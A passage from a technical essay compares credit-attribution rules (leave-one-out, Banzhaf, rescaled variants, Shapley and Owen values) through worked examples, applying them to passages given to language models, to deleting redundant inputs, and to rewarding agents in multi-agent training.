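|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 5 |
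| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 1 |

The Banzhaf values put X ahead, although Y supplied everything for its answer and X supplied half.

### Dividing by the sum

A common repair is to multiply all the scores by the same number, so that they add up correctly:

rescaled score of i = score of i × total effect / sum of the scores

Rescaling Banzhaf values gives the normalised Banzhaf index. This works for a single AND or OR because the members have equal scores and everyone else has zero. It fails when an outcome combines effects of different sizes. Suppose three participants produce an AND effect worth 1 and a fourth adds 1 alone, so the total effect is 2.

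| Rule | Each of the three | The fourth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1 | 7/4 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | 2/7 | 8/7 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, rescaled | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |

The Banzhaf values sum to 1/4 less than the total effect, and the whole shortfall comes from the AND. Rescaling distributes the missing 1/4 in proportion to the scores. The fourth participant has 4/7 of the summed scores, so it receives 4/7 of the missing amount, or 1/7, as credit for an effect it had no part in. The three participants who produced that effect receive only 1/28 each.

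Rescaled Banzhaf shifts more credit from the AND to the participant outside it as the AND gains members. If the AND has ten members instead of three, the outside participant receives 98% of the total after rescaling, although it produced half. Rescaled leave-one-out shifts credit the other way. With three members, it counts the AND's effect three times, so rescaling removes half of the fourth participant's credit for its own effect.

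Rescaling also breaks linearity. The fourth participant receives 1 if a company rescales the Banzhaf values for the AND and for the fourth participant's effect separately, but 8/7 if it combines the two effects into one outcome and rescales once. A publisher's income would depend on whether the company settles its accounts answer by answer or all at once.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states that the Shapley value is the only rule that combines efficiency (scores that add up to the total), linearity, symmetry and zero scores for null participants. Any other rule whose scores add up to the total must therefore break at least one of the other three properties. Rescaling the scores by their sum preserves symmetry and the zero scores, so it must break linearity.

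Rescaling also breaks the Banzhaf value's own additive property, 2-efficiency. In the example, the rescaled scores of two members of the AND add up to 4/7. If we merge those two into one participant, it scores 1/2, and the fourth participant's score falls from 8/7 to 1.

The only way to rescale without giving an interaction's credit to players outside it is to correct each interaction term separately, returning the missing part of the term for a group T only to the members of T. Each member then receives m(T)/|T| from that term, and a player's shares across all terms add up to its Shapley value.

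### When the sum is zero or negative

For an OR, every leave-one-out score is zero, so rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. Trinh and colleagues faced this case when they used attribution scores to label each passage as new information from the prompt or something the model had already learned. For AttriBoT, a fast leave-one-out method, they replaced negative scores with zero and divided the rest by their sum. With k passages, they labeled a passage as new information if its share was at least 1/k.

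If no score is positive, a rule sets every share to zero and labels every passage as already learned. Two interchangeable passages with new information would also get this label, even though the model took the answer from the prompt. For ContextCite, Trinh and colleagues divide by the largest positive score instead of the sum, and need the same exception. None of the four methods they tested labelled more than about 52% of the passages correctly, and guessing would label 50% correctly. Redundancy may not be the main reason for this low accuracy, since a passage can come from the training texts without the model having remembered it.

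Rescaling also magnifies small measurement errors when the scores sum to nearly zero. In an earlier example, the probability of a right answer was 0.10 with no passages, 0.90 with either of two passages and 0.91 with both. Each passage has a leave-one-out score of 0.01, and rescaling multiplies it by 40.5. If the experimenter measures one of the 0.90 probabilities as 0.89, one score doubles. The rescaled scores become 0.54 and 0.27, and one passage seems twice as important as its duplicate.

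Rescaling reverses the sign of every score when the scores have a negative sum and the total effect is positive. For example, the main part and the counterweight have leave-one-out scores of 3 and −7, which sum to −4, while the total effect is 3. Rescaling multiplies both scores by −3/4 and gives −2.25 and 5.25. These sum to 3, but the main part now has a negative score even though it produces the effect, and the counterweight that opposes it has a positive score.

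### Spreading the shortfall equally

We could add the same amount to every score instead of multiplying. This keeps linearity and symmetry, so it must break the null-participant property. Suppose a model needs three passages and a fourth is irrelevant. The Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which leaves a shortfall of 1/4. Dividing this equally among all four gives the needed passages 5/16 each and the irrelevant one 1/16.

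With 17 irrelevant passages, the same correction gives them a combined share of about 21% of the total. Each needed passage drops to 0.2625, so a publisher could profit at the others' expense by adding irrelevant text. This violates the "null player out" condition described in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025), under which removing a null participant leaves everyone else's score unchanged. The original Banzhaf values and the Shapley value both satisfy this condition.

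Paying null participants can be justified. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) studies rules that mix the Shapley value with an equal division of the total. If a company divides 10% of a payment equally among four participants and the rest by Shapley value, a null participant gets 2.5% of the payment whatever the others do, an amount the company can choose and defend.

Spreading the Banzhaf error equally offers no such control. If the other participants form a three-way AND worth 1, a null participant receives 1/16. If they form a three-way majority vote worth 1, the Banzhaf values sum to 3/2, so the correction subtracts 1/8 from everyone and the null participant's score is −1/8. The total is 1 in both cases, so the method violates even the weaker condition in the paper's title, which lets a null participant's score depend on the total but not on how the others produce it.

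### Reporting the remainder and scoring groups

An experimenter can also leave the scores alone and report what they fail to allocate:

remainder = total effect − sum of the scores

For the three-way AND with a fourth independent participant, the report would list Banzhaf values of 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, and a remainder of 1/4. Given the scores, calculating the remainder requires only the outcomes with everyone and with no one. A reader can see that the scores are not shares of the total effect, and no participant receives credit for another's effect. But the remainder doesn't show which participants it belongs to, and it can be zero even when there are errors, if they cancel.

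Group scores help to locate the interaction. The experimenter treats several participants as one and applies the usual rule. For a two-way OR, leave-one-out gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for A and B together. Naudot and colleagues point out that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. Listing the individual scores next to the group score helps to tell these cases apart. If A and B each contributed 0.5 independently, the group would still score 1, but each individual score would be 0.5.

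Grouping also saves measurements, because five paragraphs have only 32 subsets, however many sentences they contain.

When payments follow Shapley values, a publisher can raise its income by posting duplicates, and treating each publisher's passages as one group prevents this. Suppose two publishers have each posted the same fact, and either copy is enough for the answer. Each publisher receives 1/2. If one posts a second copy, each of the three interchangeable passages has a Shapley value of 1/3, and that publisher's income rises to 2/3.

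The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues also analyse, applies Shapley's method twice, first between groups and then within them. If each publisher is a group, the two copies receive 1/4 each and the rival's copy keeps its 1/2. The scores still sum to the total effect, but symmetry is lost because three interchangeable passages no longer all have the same score. The method also does not help if a publisher can register under two names.

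### Removing several participants at once

People often use attribution scores to decide what to delete. Deleting every participant with a leave-one-out score of zero can destroy the effect, as in the earlier two-way OR example.

A safer method takes no more measurements than leave-one-out. It starts with everyone and tests each participant once against the set that remains, deleting it only if the outcome stays the same without it. In an OR of two passages, the first one tested is deleted, and the second then has a leave-one-out score of 1 and stays. If the outcome is always 0 or 1 and adding a participant never lowers it, a single pass leaves no unnecessary participants, because a participant needed in a larger set is still needed in a smaller one. The order of the tests determines which members of an OR remain.

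When the outcome is graded, small losses can accumulate. Thirty deletions that each lower the probability of a right answer by 0.01 lower it by 0.3 in total, so each test should compare the result with the original outcome rather than the outcome of the previous step.

Another option is to choose the whole set D of participants to delete and measure v(N) − v(N∖D) directly, which shows in one measurement whether the deletion is safe. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that when an agent's statement could have come from any of several sources, a test of its origin has to remove those sources together.

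Results from Trinh and colleagues show why a joint test should measure both the effect of removing a group of passages and the effect of keeping only that group. Each question came with six passages, and they measured how much of the accuracy gained from all six depended on the three with the highest scores. With ContextCite's scores and the model Qwen3-32B, the top three passages alone recovered 78% of the gain. Removing them lost only 19%, so the other three recovered 81%. Either half was nearly sufficient, but an experimenter who tried only removal would have concluded that the top three hardly mattered.

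Exact Banzhaf and Shapley values are a better guide to deletion when adding a participant never lowers the outcome. A score of exactly zero then means that the participant is null, and deleting all such participants together is safe. A very small score doesn't guarantee that deletion is safe. Ten copies of a passage have Banzhaf values of about 0.002 each, so a cut-off at 0.01 would delete them all.

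### Credit in teams of AI agents

Redundancy is common in teams of AI agents because developers often build in backups. Cloning agents made every leave-one-out score zero in Jiang and colleagues' test with a team of four, and again in their main experiment, where three agents answered 50 medical questions. The scores' rank correlation with the Shapley values fell from 0.575 to 0, and their total distance from those values rose from 15.08 to 21.18 points per question.

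The second figure is the distance for a rule that gives no agent any credit. If the Shapley values were the same in both tests, leave-one-out was already about 70% as far off before the cloning as it was afterward. An operator who paid agents by leave-one-out would pay nothing to a team in which every agent had a backup, however well the team worked.

However, a reward used in training has a different purpose from a payment. It has to push each agent towards behaviour that improves the team's result, and nobody adds the rewards up. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use leave-one-out in this way for a pair of language models. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score the Solver gets when it answers alone.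 (The Solver needs a different reward, because without it there is no answer to score.)

The method works because of a standard result about learning from rewards. Let R be the team's result and let g be the direction that makes the Thinker's latest text more likely. Training moves the Thinker along the average of g × R. If b is any quantity that doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, then

average of g × (R − b) = average of g × R

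because g averages to zero over everything the Thinker might write. The Solver's solo score is such a quantity, so subtracting it leaves the average direction unchanged. Whether the agents' rewards sum to R, 2R or zero makes no difference.

Li and colleagues add that a redundant Thinker gets zero credit, which discourages it from free-riding on the Solver. The equation limits this benefit, because if the average direction is the same as with a shared reward, the improvement must come from less noise. Li and colleagues prove that the noise falls only when the solo score is a good enough baseline. They also adjust and normalise the rewards before training, which the equation doesn't cover.

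The results are mixed. Compared with giving both agents the team's reward, the method raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four models. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 25% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. The comparison also did not hold compute equal, because the method used extra evaluations.

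Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the message it sent. They replace the message with alternatives from the same agent, let the rest of the team finish, and compare the scores. Suppose three possible messages lead to scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Compared with the average of 0.7, they are worth 0.2, 0 and −0.2. If the team scores 0.4 without the agent, their leave-one-out values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

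Every leave-one-out score is 0.3 higher, so the order of the messages stays the same. But the offset differs from agent to agent, so Chen and colleagues warn that it matters when comparing credit between agents. In a two-agent team, training with their method beat the stronger of two existing methods by 8.28 percentage points on MATH500.

### When a full total rewards the wrong choice

Shapley values add up to the total effect but can lead an agent away from the team's goal. Suppose an agent can write either a rough plan for its partner or a complete answer, and the partner alone succeeds with probability 0.5.

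| The agent writes | Success alone | Success with the partner | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A complete answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The plan is better for the team, and leave-one-out rewards it more than the complete answer. The Shapley value does the opposite, because half of the score depends on how the agent would do without its partner.

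Triantafyllou and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for blame. They require that an agent's blame never rise when it alone changes its behaviour and the change helps the team or does no harm. No rule can guarantee this together with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for null agents.

Their compromise, average participation, can leave some blame unassigned by design. For every non-empty set of agents, it calculates how much the team would gain if that set behaved optimally, and splits the gain equally among the members who are not null. An agent's blame is its average share over all the sets. In the earlier example with four agents, the rule assigns all the blame if correcting any one agent would be enough, 11/15 if two must change, 1/3 if three must and 1/15 if all four must, so it explains very little of a failure that can be fixed only if everyone changes. It never assigns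 more than the total, and it satisfies a weaker version of the condition on helpful changes.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, find a similar conflict in credit for intellectual work. They prove that if credit is efficient, additive and never negative, it can't depend on the options a contributor rejected. Suppose a software engineer can write a feature from scratch, which is worth 0.1, or use someone else's library, which is worth 1 but leaves the engineer nothing to add. If null participants also get zero credit, the engineer earns 0.1 for writing the feature, since nobody else contributes, and 0 for using the library, so the engineer does better by choosing the version that is worse for everyone else.

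We can remove the conflict by dividing the value equally among all who would contribute under at least one option. The engineer then gets 0.05 for writing the feature and 0.5 for using the library. This rule is efficient and gives null participants zero, but it is not additive.

### Which rule answers which question

| Question | Rule or test | Does the sum have to match the total effect? |
|---|---|---|
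| What happens if this one participant goes? | Leave-one-out | No |
| What does this participant achieve by itself? | Add-one-in | No |
| Can these participants all go? | Remove them together, or one at a time with new scores after each removal | No |
| How should we divide a fixed payment? | Shapley, or the Owen value if one owner controls several participants | Yes |
| What percentage of the effect does each source explain? | Shapley, if no score is negative | Yes |
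| How much does a participant matter on average when a random half of the others is present? | Banzhaf, with the remainder | No |
| Which training examples are probably mislabelled? | Banzhaf or another semivalue, tested on known errors | No |
| Which participants work together or replace each other? | Interaction terms, or tests of pairs and groups | No, for the individual scores |
| How should we reward an agent during training? | Leave-one-out, or a comparison of alternative messages | No |
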